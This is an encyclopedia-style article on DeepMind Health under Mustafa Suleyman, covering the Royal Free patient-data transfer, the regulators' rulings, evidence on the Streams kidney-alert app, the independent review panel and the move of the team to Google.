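# Mustafa Suleyman's leadership of DeepMind Health and later reflections on it

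## DeepMind Health and Suleyman's case for it

Mustafa Suleyman is a British technology entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in 2010 and now heads Microsoft's consumer AI unit, Microsoft AI. He began his career in charity and government work rather than computing. As a teenager he helped set up the Muslim Youth Helpline, a telephone counselling service. After dropping out of Oxford he worked on human rights policy for the Mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, then started a consultancy that applied conflict resolution methods to social problems. He was DeepMind's chief product officer until Google bought the company in 2014, then became DeepMind's head of applied AI, responsible for getting its technology into Google's products.

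In February 2016 Suleyman launched DeepMind Health, a division that built software for hospitals and researched medical AI. Its first partner was the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust (the Royal Free), one of the largest hospital groups in Britain's tax-funded National Health Service. The Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust had broken the law by doing so.

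### From first contact to the second contract

Powles and Hodson (2017), two critics of the deal, give the fullest account of the early dates in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Royal Free clinicians approach DeepMind about building software with the trust's patient data |
| 29 September 2015 | The Royal Free and Google UK Limited sign an eight-page information sharing agreement |
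| 18 November 2015 | Patient records begin to flow to servers that process them for DeepMind |
| December 2015 | Live tests of the Streams app begin at the Royal Free |
| 28 January 2016 | DeepMind and the Royal Free sign a non-binding memorandum on a broader partnership, which stays out of public view until June |
| 24 February 2016 | DeepMind announces DeepMind Health and Streams, without mentioning how much data it holds |
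| 29 April 2016 | *New Scientist* reveals the extent of the data |
| July 2016 | DeepMind stops using Streams until it has registered the app as a medical device |
| 10 November 2016 | New agreements replace the 2015 one; DeepMind announces a five-year partnership on 22 November |

Other accounts give slightly different dates but the same order of events. Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law* puts the first signing on 30 September, and the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), an outside body DeepMind appointed to scrutinise the division, says the transfer ran from October into November 2015. DeepMind had the records for three months before the public heard of the project, and for more than five months before anyone outside it could see how many records there were.

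The first agreement was also much broader than the app. Besides kidney alerts, it covered "real time clinical analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support" across a range of conditions and organs. The records went back to 2010 and included every admission, discharge and transfer, along with five years of blood tests.

### What Streams did with a blood test

Acute kidney injury (AKI) is a sudden loss of kidney function that can kill if doctors miss it. It causes few or no symptoms early on, so doctors check the blood for a rise in creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail to clear it. At the Royal Free, clinicians used to read these results in batches on desktop computers, usually at the end of the working day. Laboratory staff telephoned the ward when a result looked like AKI, and ward doctors who wanted a kidney specialist paged one.

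*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management* (Connell, Montgomery and colleagues, 2019) describes what replaced this. As soon as the laboratory released a creatinine result, Streams ran it through a detection rule that compared it with the patient's baseline and graded any injury from stage 1 to stage 3. If the rule flagged acute kidney injury (AKI), Streams sent an alert to the iPhones of the kidney specialists on duty and, for stages 2 and 3, to a team of nurses who looked after deteriorating patients. With each alert, the app showed the trend in the patient's creatinine, past diagnoses, earlier episodes of AKI and any life-threatening complication. The specialists used the app to decide whom to see first, aimed to review each case within two hours, and put a treatment protocol in the patient's notes. Streams sent a second alert if the kidneys had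 not recovered after 48 hours, or sooner if the injury got worse.

None of this used machine learning. NHS England had published the rule in June 2014 for hospitals to build into their laboratory systems, and it does not change in response to the data it processes. DeepMind's *Why doesn't Streams use AI?* acknowledges that the rule raises false alarms for people with chronic kidney disease and does not account for whether a patient is eight years old or 92. In 2015 DeepMind applied for ethical approval to develop a better rule with AI, using de-personalised Royal Free data. DeepMind says it dropped the plan because clinicians told the team that getting anyone to act on a result in time was a harder problem, and because the team was too small to do both.

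Powles and Hodson were not satisfied with this. The 2015 agreement did not stop DeepMind from applying AI to the records, and they thought that neither party had explained why an AI company was a good choice to build what was mainly a display for existing data. DeepMind answered that the delivery system had to come first, because a hospital that runs on paper and pagers cannot deliver an AI warning to a doctor.

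### Controller, processor and direct care

Under the Data Protection Act 1998, then in force, a data controller was whoever determined the purposes and manner of processing personal data. A data processor was an outside party that handled the data on the controller's behalf. The controller carried the main legal duties and the liability. On paper, the Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind was the processor, much like any other software supplier the trust might hire.

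Powles and Hodson argued that the paper did not settle whether DeepMind was only a processor. DeepMind was storing, structuring and formatting the records with expertise that the Royal Free lacked, and they thought this discretion arguably made it a joint controller. The lawyers hired by the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, so the Royal Free was responsible for any breach during testing.

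Direct care is the prevention, investigation and treatment of illness in an identified individual. NHS staff can normally share a patient's records for direct care on implied consent, without asking each time. A Royal Free inpatient whose blood test triggers an AKI alert easily fits this definition, but someone who had a broken bone set there in 2011 and never came back does not obviously fit it. The transfer included records of both kinds of patient. The Royal Free said that more than one in six inpatients had AKI. Streams monitored a larger share, since it checked everyone who had the blood test, but the transferred records also covered people who had never had one.

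### Suleyman's argument

Suleyman's case for DeepMind Health began with avoidable deaths. In *Working with the NHS to build lifesaving technology* (2016), he wrote that at least ten thousand people a year die in UK hospitals from entirely preventable causes, and that some 40% of patients could avoid intensive care if the right clinician acted sooner. He was not always careful with the first number. The Verge Today's *Deepmind nhs data streams app new deal* (2016) reports that he told the *Financial Times* that ten thousand people a year die from acute kidney injury (AKI) alone, all preventably. His own post does not support this much stronger claim about the condition his app addressed.

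Suleyman blamed bad technology. Nurses and doctors were "still wrestling with pagers and paper-based systems to save lives", he said in Royal Free London's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership*. This part of his case is well supported. The review panel, which DeepMind funded but did not control, reported that the average NHS trust ran 160 different computer systems, and that some clinicians were sending each other scans over Snapchat because nothing official worked as well.

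In *Putting patients at the heart of DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and his DeepMind Health colleague Dominic King (2016) blamed hospitals' poor tools on top-down development, which often repurposed products built for other industries thousands of miles from an NHS ward. They proposed putting engineers beside the people who would use the software. Streams came about this way. Chris Laing, a kidney consultant at the Royal Free, helped design it and oversaw two pilots, according to Digital Health's *Google’s AI outfit focuses on health tech*.

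In an essay for the review panel's 2017 report, Suleyman recalled that DeepMind had looked for ethical uses of AI in food distribution, transport, drug discovery and other fields before settling on health care, where it thought it could contribute most. AKI was a good place to begin because it was common and hard to prevent, and what worked for it should carry over to other conditions. The launch statement, DeepMind (2016), committed the division to the principle of universal care, free at the point of use. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote that companies building for an institution like the NHS must "serve society's priorities and not outrun them". In a lecture at the Royal Society of Arts that November, Suleyman called on companies, governments and civil society to hold technologists to account for the effects of their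 work.

Together, these points make a serious argument. The hospital already has the test result that could save the patient but fails to deliver it. Technology companies are good at this kind of delivery, and the NHS's existing suppliers had not fixed the problem, so keeping such companies out also harms patients.

Suleyman's case for DeepMind Health was always broader than kidney care. In talks during 2016, he described a "truly digital NHS" with a single underlying record for each patient and open standards that would let small companies build specialist tools on top. At a festival in September, he spoke of using DeepMind's technologies to "radically transform the NHS". Powles and Hodson contrast these speeches with the assurances Google and the Royal Free were giving at the time that the data served only an app for kidney injury. Those assurances are hard to reconcile with Suleyman's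 ambition, whatever its merits.

### The business model

DeepMind Health also planned to make money. Sebastian Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* (March 2026), a book about DeepMind, that the division meant to work for hospitals free at first and later take a share of what they saved. Digital Health reported that the Royal Free was paying a minimal amount for a limited period, and Suleyman said at the time that he expected prices to "default to market rate" when the agreement ended in 2021. He also wanted to move towards payment by outcome, which he thought could be among the most useful changes DeepMind made to the health service.

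The January 2016 memorandum, as Powles and Hodson summarise it, promised both parties benefits besides money. The Royal Free would gain in reputation from its alliance with DeepMind, and DeepMind would get a place to test products, clinical guidance on what to build, and data for machine learning research. Suleyman wrote openly about this research interest in his 2017 essay, calling the data that better hospital systems would generate a crucial asset for research.

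None of this contradicts the public case. Payment by outcome would tie the company's income to the benefit it promised, but somebody would have to measure that benefit.

### Two hours a day

The best-known claim for Streams is that it saved nurses up to two hours a day. It first appears in DeepMind (2017), a February post that attributed the estimate to "some of the nurses" shortly after the app went live and said a full evaluation would follow. Suleyman and King's July post reported it as what nurses said, without noting that it was an early estimate from some of them. DeepMind (2019) repeated the claim two years later and attributed it to "clinicians".

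The evaluation did not measure staff time. The closest evidence comes from interviews with 19 members of staff, reported by Connell, Black and colleagues (2019) in *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 2)*. One kidney doctor thought that looking up results on a phone must save "at least a couple of hours in a day", but doubted that anyone could analyse it. Others valued the speed, and one nurse said that the app had definitely saved lives. But some junior staff had more work, with up to eight or nine extra referrals on some days. Staff also complained about false alerts and the anxiety of being half responsible for another team's patients.

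The figure of two hours saved a day is an honest report, but only of what some users felt. Suleyman's forecast that the finished product would free over half a million hours a year at the Royal Free has even less evidence behind it. At two hours a day each, nearly 700 clinicians would have to use the app every day of the year to save that much time, whereas the team in the evaluation had 47 members and six phones.

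### What happened to patients

Two further papers from 2019 measured clinical results. The emergency study by Connell and colleagues covered patients who arrived with AKI, and *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)*, by Connell, Raine and colleagues, covered those who developed it in hospital. Suleyman and several DeepMind staff co-authored both.

In each study, the researchers compared the Royal Free Hospital before the new system (May 2016 to January 2017) and after it (May to September 2017), then compared the change with that at Barnet General, a hospital in the same trust that did not have Streams. The emergency study covered 1,205 cases at the Royal Free Hospital and 1,437 at Barnet, and the inpatient study covered 1,474 and 1,004. The main outcome was kidney recovery, defined as creatinine returning to within 120% of the patient's baseline by discharge. The table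 gives the estimated step change at the Royal Free Hospital as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Outcome | Emergency patients | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney recovery by discharge | 1.03 (0.56–1.87) | 1.00 (0.58–1.71) |
| Death within 30 days | 0.44 (0.19–1.01) | 1.18 (0.55–2.52) |
| Worsening AKI stage | 1.22 (0.30–4.89) | 1.96 (0.86–4.47) |
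| Admission to intensive care or kidney unit | 1.26 (0.57–2.79) | 1.50 (0.57–4.00) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1.59 (0.78–3.28) | 1.22 (0.65–2.29) |

None of these is statistically significant. The figures for deaths, which matter most to Suleyman's argument, point in opposite directions in the two groups, and the intervals are wide enough to allow for a real benefit or a real harm. Recovery among emergency patients began to improve week by week after the launch, but not significantly more than at Barnet. Cardiac arrests across the Royal Free Hospital fell by nearly half (odds ratio 0.55), but they also fell at Barnet, with no significant difference between the hospitals.

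Care did get faster. Specialists looked at alerts within a median of 11.5 minutes for emergency patients and 14 minutes for inpatients. In a sample of emergency case notes, the share of AKI cases that went unrecognised fell from 12.4% (33 of 266) to 3.3% (8 of 242). Doctors stopped or adjusted kidney-damaging drugs after a median of 145 minutes, down from 207.5, but treatment for sepsis and urinary obstruction did not speed up significantly. The drop in missed cases is Streams' best result, but it comes from one hospital with no comparison. A case also counted as recognised if someone wrote it in the notes, which the new protocol required specialists to do.

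Connell and colleagues offer several reasons why recovery did not measurably improve despite quicker recognition. Creatinine rises hours or days after the damage, so even an instant alert may come too late. The Royal Free Hospital was already doing better than average, with 15% of its emergency AKI patients dying within 30 days against 18.1% of AKI patients nationally, and Barnet was running its own improvement schemes. The trial period also lasted only 18 weeks, between May and September. And because the app was introduced together with a specialist response team and a treatment protocol, nobody can separate the software's effect from theirs.

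The only clear improvement over Barnet was in the average cost of an inpatient admission with AKI, which fell by £2,123 more at the Royal Free Hospital (confidence interval £222 to £4,024). DeepMind hoped to share in savings of this kind, but the figure leaves out the cost of the technology. Connell and colleagues estimated that the system would pay for itself if it cost less than about £1,600 per admission. They had no figure for its actual cost, and the Royal Free was still paying DeepMind's introductory price.

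## The Royal Free dispute and Suleyman's 2017 admission

Suleyman defended the deal most fully in November 2016, when DeepMind announced its new five-year partnership with the Royal Free. In a *Wired* interview quoted in ITPro's *DeepMind's co-founder says access to NHS data is essential* (2016), he said of the patient data, "We absolutely had good reason to access it in the first place." He said DeepMind was a processor working for the hospital, like every other technology company in the field, and that anyone who doubted it could look at other trusts' software contracts. He called the arrangement "entirely standard and entirely conventional". He argued that patients who go into hospital give implied consent for it to use their information for their direct care, and that the data served no other purpose. BioSpace reports that he blamed the bad headlines on "a group with a particular view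 to peddle".

Critics had asked why clinicians tried out Streams before DeepMind had registered it with the medical devices regulator. Suleyman replied that it had needed no approval because "we were really only in testing and development". That is difficult to reconcile with his point about implied consent, which covers direct care. If the app was only in testing, it is hard to see whose care the records were used for.

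Suleyman had also offered a weaker defence that May, just after *New Scientist* revealed the scale of the transfer. He told the *Guardian* that DeepMind had scored 100% on the NHS's information governance toolkit, and that almost nobody else had scored so high. The *Guardian* later cut the part of his quotation that incorrectly described the NHS body behind the toolkit as approving data-sharing agreements. The campaign group medConfidential (2016) pointed out that applicants score themselves on the toolkit, and that nobody had disputed DeepMind's ability to keep data secure. According to Powles and Hodson, about 1,500 outside organisations had filled in the same form, which tests computer security and not whether a transfer is justified.

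### The critics' case and DeepMind's reply

The critics were a small group. Hal Hodson broke the story at *New Scientist* and then wrote the March 2017 paper with Julia Powles, a Cambridge academic. medConfidential complained to the regulators in June 2016. None of them objected to hospitals sending kidney alerts to phones.

Powles and Hodson accepted that implied consent covered patients whose blood tests led doctors to monitor them for AKI. They argued that for everyone else in the dataset, the trust needed either explicit consent or approval under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which lets the health secretary authorise the use of confidential records without consent. The trust had neither. It began its privacy impact assessment nine days after signing the agreement and left out the historical records. Powles and Hodson also worried about Google's power over the health service. DeepMind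 had promised never to link the records to Google accounts. They saw no reason to doubt its sincerity, but the promise had little or no basis in the contract.

DeepMind and the Royal Free responded that the paper "completely misrepresents the reality of how the NHS uses technology to process data". In May 2017 Dominic King and five other DeepMind Health staff and advisers sent the journal a letter listing 37 alleged factual errors and unsupported statements, along with ten complaints about the paper's references. Suleyman did not sign it. In *Editorial DeepMind*, Kun (2018) printed the letter in full, offered both sides space to argue, and stood by the decision to publish the paper. Some of the 37 items are differences of opinion; in one, the signatories call a passage "factually incorrect" and, in the next sentence, "an unsubstantiated opinion".

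Nicola Perrin, who worked on data policy at the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, took a position between the two. In The Verge's *Google's DeepMind made 'inexcusable' errors handling UK health data, says report*, Perrin said the paper made important points but gave an "overly-critical" reading of the 2015 agreement. Perrin had "no doubt that both DeepMind and the Royal Free made mistakes", and thought both had learned from them. Perrin also thought new technology could improve care, but only if people trusted the NHS to protect their data.

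Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) both examined the dispute. Caldicott was the official adviser on the confidentiality of health and care data in England and had no statutory powers at the time. She gave the Royal Free her final opinion in a letter of 20 February 2017, which Sky News published on 15 May. The ICO, which could enforce the law, ruled on 3 July against the Royal Free, as data controller, and not against DeepMind.

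### Testing and direct care

The Royal Free argued that it could share records with DeepMind on implied consent because Streams was a tool for direct care. Caldicott rejected this argument based on the trust's own account. In October 2016 she wrote to the ICO, in the National Data Guardian's *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), that the trust had described only small tests of a prototype, meant to refine its design and functions. Three tests had taken place by then, each lasting two to six days with at most six clinicians. No clinician had yet used the app to provide direct care, so implied consent could not be the legal basis.

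In December she argued more generally, in the National Data Guardian's letter *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016), that developing new technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it. She added that implied consent must match what patients would reasonably expect, and she did not believe that it had here. Suleyman received a copy of the letter. He may not have known her view when he gave his November interview, but he had it in writing for more than six months before he publicly admitted any mistakes.

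Royal Free London answered that NHS hospitals routinely use real data to check new systems, and that no responsible hospital would deploy an untested one. Caldicott agreed that testing mattered. She also accepted that organisations needed clearer guidance, which gives some support to the trust's claim that it was working in new territory. DeepMind's review panel, whose unpaid members the company called Independent Reviewers, had asked her for such guidance in July 2016. Their chair, Julian Huppert, wrote that the definition of direct care left "an unhelpful grey area", and suggested a third category with stronger safeguards, such as access logs and notice to patients. In her reply, enclosed with *Request for information*, Caldicott (2016) wrote that her latest review had heard no evidence that the definition needed changing.

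The ICO agreed with Caldicott and rejected the direct care argument. It also found that the Royal Free had shown no valid legal condition for using the records in safety testing. The law firm A&O Shearman observed in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* that the main failings would have been the same if the trust had tested the app by itself. This observation helps DeepMind answer the charge that Google's involvement made the sharing unlawful, but it does not help the Royal Free, whose reply explained why testing is necessary without explaining why it counts as treatment.

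In a later statement, *Data driven innovation and meeting patients' reasonable expectations about data use*, Caldicott called the use of the data "very well-intentioned" but still disputed its legal basis.

### The number of records

medConfidential asked what direct care purpose could justify sending DeepMind the records of someone who visited the emergency department, had no blood test and would never return. The agreement itself gave a reason for the five years of history: "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product". The Royal Free gave a different one in May 2016, that clinicians needed past tests and diagnoses to spot trends. Powles and Hodson thought that the second reason proved too much. If a hospital may share everyone's records in case they need an alert one day, then DeepMind could hold the records of every patient in the NHS.

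This is the strongest part of DeepMind's reply. According to the letter printed by Kun, a hospital cannot know which patients will come back, and the detection rule needs their old results when they do. Every electronic records system stores data on people who are not currently ill. A GP's surgery, for example, keeps healthy patients' records even if an outside company hosts them. Powles and Hodson had given broken bones as an example of irrelevant history, but DeepMind pointed out that a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop AKI.

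All this is a good argument for a working alert system, which Streams had been since early 2017, but it is much less convincing for the period in dispute, when a handful of clinicians were testing a prototype for a few days at a time. The Royal Free did need some real records to check that the app displayed them correctly, but neither party explained why it needed 1.6 million. By mid-2017 DeepMind had built a large set of simulated hospital data for testing, which the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel praised.

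According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that the Royal Free had failed to show that the number of records was necessary and proportionate, and that the transfer was potentially excessive. It did not say how many records would have been acceptable. Caldicott had considered going further in October 2016, when she told the ICO that she would like to suggest that the trust think about taking the data back, and suspend its monthly updates to DeepMind while the app was out of use. The following month, the new contract left the number of patients unchanged.

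### Telling patients

Neither organisation told patients before the transfer. Powles and Hodson thought that a letter or email to past and present patients would have prevented much of the trouble that followed. Even where a hospital may lawfully use patients' records without their consent, patients who know about it can complain or object.

Both officials agreed with the critics. Caldicott concluded that the Royal Free had made too little effort to inform patients or let them object. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, said in the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) that patients would not have reasonably expected this use of their information, and that the trust "could and should have been far more transparent". The ICO also found that patients could not exercise their legal right to stop the processing because they did not know about it. DeepMind contested little of this, and Suleyman's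 admission centred on it.

### Whether DeepMind only followed instructions

Suleyman's claim that DeepMind was only a processor held up better than his others, though critics had reasons to doubt it. Powles and Hodson cited the ICO's own guidance, which gives the example of a car rental firm that hires a tracking company. The rental firm decides that it wants its cars back, but the tracking company uses its own secret methods to choose what data to collect and how to analyse them, so it is a controller too. They thought DeepMind resembled the tracking company. The law also required a written contract under which the processor acts only on the controller's instructions, and they found no such limit in the 2015 agreement. Caldicott also worried that parts of the contract read like an agreement between two controllers.

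DeepMind's application for ethical approval to do AI research gave the critics another argument. In a letter to the Partnership on AI, an industry group that included DeepMind, medConfidential (2017) quoted DeepMind's statement in the application that the Royal Free had given it "full approval to conduct research" on an anonymised copy of the records, provided that the ethics reviewers agreed. DeepMind had told the press that any research would also need a separate collaboration agreement with the Royal Free. The application shows that DeepMind had its own plans for the data, but not that it carried them out. The Royal Free said that no AI research had taken place.

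DeepMind answered that Royal Free clinicians had decided which data to send and that the trust had approved it. The ICO accepted that DeepMind was a processor, so the trust alone bore the legal blame. The critics later objected that the ICO had assumed DeepMind's status rather than tested it, but the finding stood. The ICO did criticise the contract for not doing enough to minimise the data or keep its purpose narrow.

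Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) counts breaches of at least four of the Act's eight principles. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead it asked the Royal Free to sign an undertaking to establish a proper legal basis for the project and any future trials, explain how it would respect patient confidentiality, complete a privacy impact assessment, and commission an audit. SCL's *Royal Free and the Road to Hell* (2017), an editorial for technology lawyers, welcomes the project but complains that the trust had merely promised to do what the law already required. The trust's public status did not explain the leniency, since the ICO had fined councils and charities for other breaches.

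### The admission of July 2017

Suleyman and King published their response on the day of the ruling. Although the ICO had made no finding against DeepMind, they wrote that "we need to reflect on our own actions too".

They first admitted that, in their hurry to make a difference, they had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data, and the fears that a well-known technology company would raise. They had thought of Streams as technology for clinicians, not as something that should be accountable to patients and the public. They wrote, "We got that wrong, and we need to do better." This passage, the frankest in the post, concerns DeepMind's whole approach and not just its publicity.

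Their second, milder concession was that the 2015 agreement "could have been much more detailed" about the project and the rules for handling data. This understated the problem, since the agreement let DeepMind build tools for almost any condition. medConfidential suspected that someone had pasted it together from other documents. The agreement listed six of the seven Caldicott principles, the NHS's rules on confidential data, and left out the one added in 2013.

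Suleyman and King also called it a mistake not to have publicised the work when it began in 2015. They did not mention the launch in February 2016, when DeepMind publicised Streams but not the patient records behind it. Leaving out the records did at least as much damage, because patients then had to learn about the data from *New Scientist*.

Finally, they said they had not done enough to inform patients or to invite them to challenge and shape DeepMind's priorities. They pointed to a new engagement strategy and a first big open event in September 2016. The BMJ describes a half-day meeting at Google's London headquarters for more than 120 patients, carers and researchers, held after privacy advocates raised difficult questions about the pilot.

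The change since November is clearest side by side.

| Subject | Suleyman, November 2016 | Suleyman and King, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 agreement | "entirely standard and entirely conventional" | "could have been much more detailed" |
| Patients | They give implied consent | DeepMind "didn't do enough" to make them aware |
| Outside voices | Critics have "a particular view to peddle" | "Respected voices" rightly want more public discussion |
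| DeepMind's legal role | Processor | Processor |
| Need for the records | "Good reason" | No comment |

The post's tone was completely different, but the legal position had not changed. Suleyman and King reported that the ICO "wasn't satisfied that there was a legal basis" for the testing, but did not say whether they agreed. They did not mention the figure of 1.6 million. They stressed that the findings were about the Royal Free, that DeepMind had acted on its instructions throughout, and that nobody had raised concerns about data security. They did not apologise to patients or withdraw what Suleyman had said about the critics, whose main complaints the ICO had just upheld. The "respected voices" they named were the National Data Guardian and Understanding Patient Data, a group that promotes public discussion of health data, but they did not mention Powles, Hodson or medConfidential.

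### When DeepMind invited the reviewers

In the post, Suleyman and King made the doubtful claim that they had invited nine Independent Reviewers "long before any regulatory or media criticism". *New Scientist* published its first article on 29 April 2016, and *Google DeepMind* (Caldicott, 2016) notes that the ICO had contacted the trust by 12 May.

Sources disagree about the panel's origin. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel reported that DeepMind announced it together with DeepMind Health, which launched on 24 February 2016. The company's reply to that report, DeepMind Health's *Independent Reviewers* (2017), also dates it to February. But the Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel*, a notice for a press briefing at which Huppert spoke, dates the invitations to June 2016 and describes them as a response to criticism. Huppert wrote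 in his email to Caldicott of 6 July 2016 that the reviewers had "recently been asked to serve". The launch announcement, as DeepMind now publishes it, promises that clinicians and patients will lead on "oversight and governance" but does not mention a panel.

DeepMind may have planned the panel in February and recruited its members later, which would reconcile most of this. But February was only nine weeks before the first article, and Huppert's email fits June better. The claim of "long before" is exaggerated if the correct date is February and false if it is June.

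### Prismall v Google

Several years later, Andrew Prismall, a former Royal Free patient, sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. He first relied on data protection law, but dropped that claim after the Supreme Court ruled in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that such claimants must prove individual damage. He then sued for misuse of private information, where courts can award damages just for losing control of the information.

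He brought the case as a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone with the same interest. To avoid examining 1.6 million medical histories, his lawyers asked for a uniform minimum sum for each patient, so the claim could rely only on facts true of them all. It therefore had to succeed even for the patient with the weakest case, someone who had gone to hospital once, perhaps with a minor complaint they had discussed openly, and whose record contained little else. In May 2023 Mrs Justice Heather Williams held in the High Court that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than trivial damages, and she threw the case out without a trial. The Court of Appeal upheld her decision in December 2024 and said that representative claims of this kind will always be very hard to bring.

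Google and DeepMind therefore won without a court finding that the data sharing was proper. The Royal Free was not a defendant, and the judges did not have to decide whether testing was direct care or whether DeepMind needed so many records. They also did not reconsider the ICO's ruling. The transferred records included HIV diagnoses, drug overdoses and abortions. A patient with a history like that might have had a much stronger claim alone, but the design of the case kept any such history out of the argument.

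## The transfer to Google and Suleyman's departure

In a July 2017 post, Suleyman and King cited the Independent Reviewers as evidence that DeepMind wanted scrutiny. The reviewers published their first report two days later. In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017), Suleyman promised to keep inviting "people of integrity" to challenge the work. Sixteen months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and the panel closed.

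### The reviewers and their powers

Suleyman chose all nine reviewers. They included *The Lancet*'s editor Richard Horton, the technology investor Eileen Burbidge, and the former MP Julian Huppert, whom the others elected as chair. None had worked with Suleyman, and many had never met him. He wrote in his essay for the 2017 report that DeepMind needed people who would "yell at us".

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel worked on unusually generous terms. According to the panel, its members signed no secrecy agreement, could talk to the press whenever they liked, and could hire any expert without DeepMind's approval. DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year and agreed to raise the sum when it spent £59,315. Hetan Shah, the head of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should do the same. But the panel's only formal duty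 was to publish an annual report, and nothing obliged DeepMind to follow its advice.

DeepMind also kept control of appointments. In 2017 the reviewers called the way Suleyman had personally selected them "ad hoc" and suggested staggered three-year terms. The second report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel set out the rules they agreed with DeepMind the following year. New members would start with a one-year term. The panel's chair and a DeepMind Health representative would nominate them, but Suleyman, whose work the panel examined, would make the final decision as DeepMind's head of applied AI. Members, who had been unpaid until then, would receive £6,157 a year. They would give DeepMind five working days' notice of anything they published apart from the annual review, but DeepMind could not censor them.

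### Two annual reports

The 2017 report was favourable overall. Its summary boxes list nine commendations and seven concerns, one of them about a contract that DeepMind had already replaced. A security firm hired by the panel found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten minor and one of medium severity. The reviewers were more worried about how Streams would fare in hospitals that had not helped design it, and about DeepMind's failure to explain its relationship with Google to the public. They said little about the data transfer and left it to the ICO, because their lawyers had found no breach by DeepMind.

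medConfidential complained that the report "answers none of the obvious questions" about the unlawful copying of data. It also thought the panel had let DeepMind off too lightly for carrying on after Caldicott's letter of December 2016. The press briefing did not help the reviewers' reputation. Quartz reports that DeepMind got in touch afterwards to explain that Burbidge may have misspoken, since Streams used no AI. Huppert could offer only his "interpretation" of what DeepMind had originally planned to do with NHS data. After a year with almost unrestricted access, the reviewers should have been clearer about both.

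By June 2018 DeepMind had kept several of its promises. It had published its contracts with two more hospital trusts, Taunton and Yeovil, and hired a specialist in NHS data governance. The reviewers called its work with patients the area of "most radical transformation", but they still found too few people from ethnic minorities and poorer communities in its patient group. They also objected that paying members in shop vouchers disadvantaged the poorest. DeepMind was still developing the Verifiable Data Audit, a tamper-proof log of every use of patient data, which it had announced in March 2017.

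The 2018 report was more critical about money and Google. The reviewers did not believe that DeepMind Health had a hidden profit motive, but warned that people would suspect one until it explained its business model. They had seen no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and the contracts they reviewed restricted what DeepMind could do with it. They were less sure that DeepMind's voluntary promises would last if Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, ordered the division to break one, or if a new chief executive took over. They asked DeepMind to specify what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet, and to find ways to make its commitments survive either event.

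The reviewers also questioned a promise on DeepMind's website that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". DeepMind's breast cancer research already used a Google cloud service, though for scans with the patients' identities removed. The reviewers considered Google's cloud secure and did not object to its use, but they wanted DeepMind to explain in simple language what "never be connected" meant.

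In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) promised to share a business model once the company had developed it further. He wrote that the hospitals remained in full control of the data and that DeepMind was legally bound to follow their instructions. This was a fair summary of the contracts, but the panel had asked about promises beyond them. King's reply did not mention Google or Alphabet.

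### The legal audit of Streams

The Royal Free hired the law firm Linklaters to carry out the audit that the ICO had required, and published the result in June 2018. Linklaters (2018) concluded that the trust's use of Streams was lawful, with some room for improvement. According to Royal Free London, the auditors found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide the app, under the trust's direction, and had no permission to use it for anything else. They found no reason to doubt the security of the data.

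DeepMind's *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* lists three recommendations that the company received. The contract should require DeepMind to tell the trust if it thought an instruction broke data protection law. DeepMind should keep checking on staff who had remote access to the systems. The trust should end the January 2016 memorandum on a broader partnership, which DeepMind agreed was no longer relevant.

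The audit is good evidence that Streams was operating lawfully by 2018. It is a much weaker defence of the original transfer, although the auditors argued that testing the app had also been an aspect of direct care. They judged confidentiality by whether the disclosure would trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional. The ICO asked Caldicott for her view, and her reply, National Data Guardian (2018), expressed "fundamental disagreement" and held that the test should be what the patient would reasonably expect. The auditors had relied largely on a case from 2000 that concerned anonymised data and came before the Human Rights Act took effect, and she thought later cases had moved towards the patient's point of view.

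Caldicott acknowledged that only the courts could settle the law, and she welcomed the evidence that Streams helped clinicians. But she still did not accept that testing was direct care. She also doubted whether the data processing was proportionate, even for the working app, because the trust was processing so many people's records to benefit relatively few.

In July 2019 the ICO told the trust that the trust had completed everything required of it, and that there were "no further outstanding concerns" about the current processing of data in Streams.

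### Google takes over the health team

On 13 November 2018, Suleyman, King and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018). They wrote that Google's experience with products used by billions of people would help Streams reach patients around the world, and that they wanted Streams to become "an AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere". The team would stay in London under King, and DeepMind would keep doing medical research with academic partners.

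The announcement did not mention Suleyman's role or the future of the Independent Reviewers. Suleyman had built DeepMind Health into a unit of about 100 people. *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019) reports that when the unit transferred, the DeepMind Health name disappeared and Suleyman lost day-to-day control. Turner and Bergen do not say who made that decision or whether he agreed with it.

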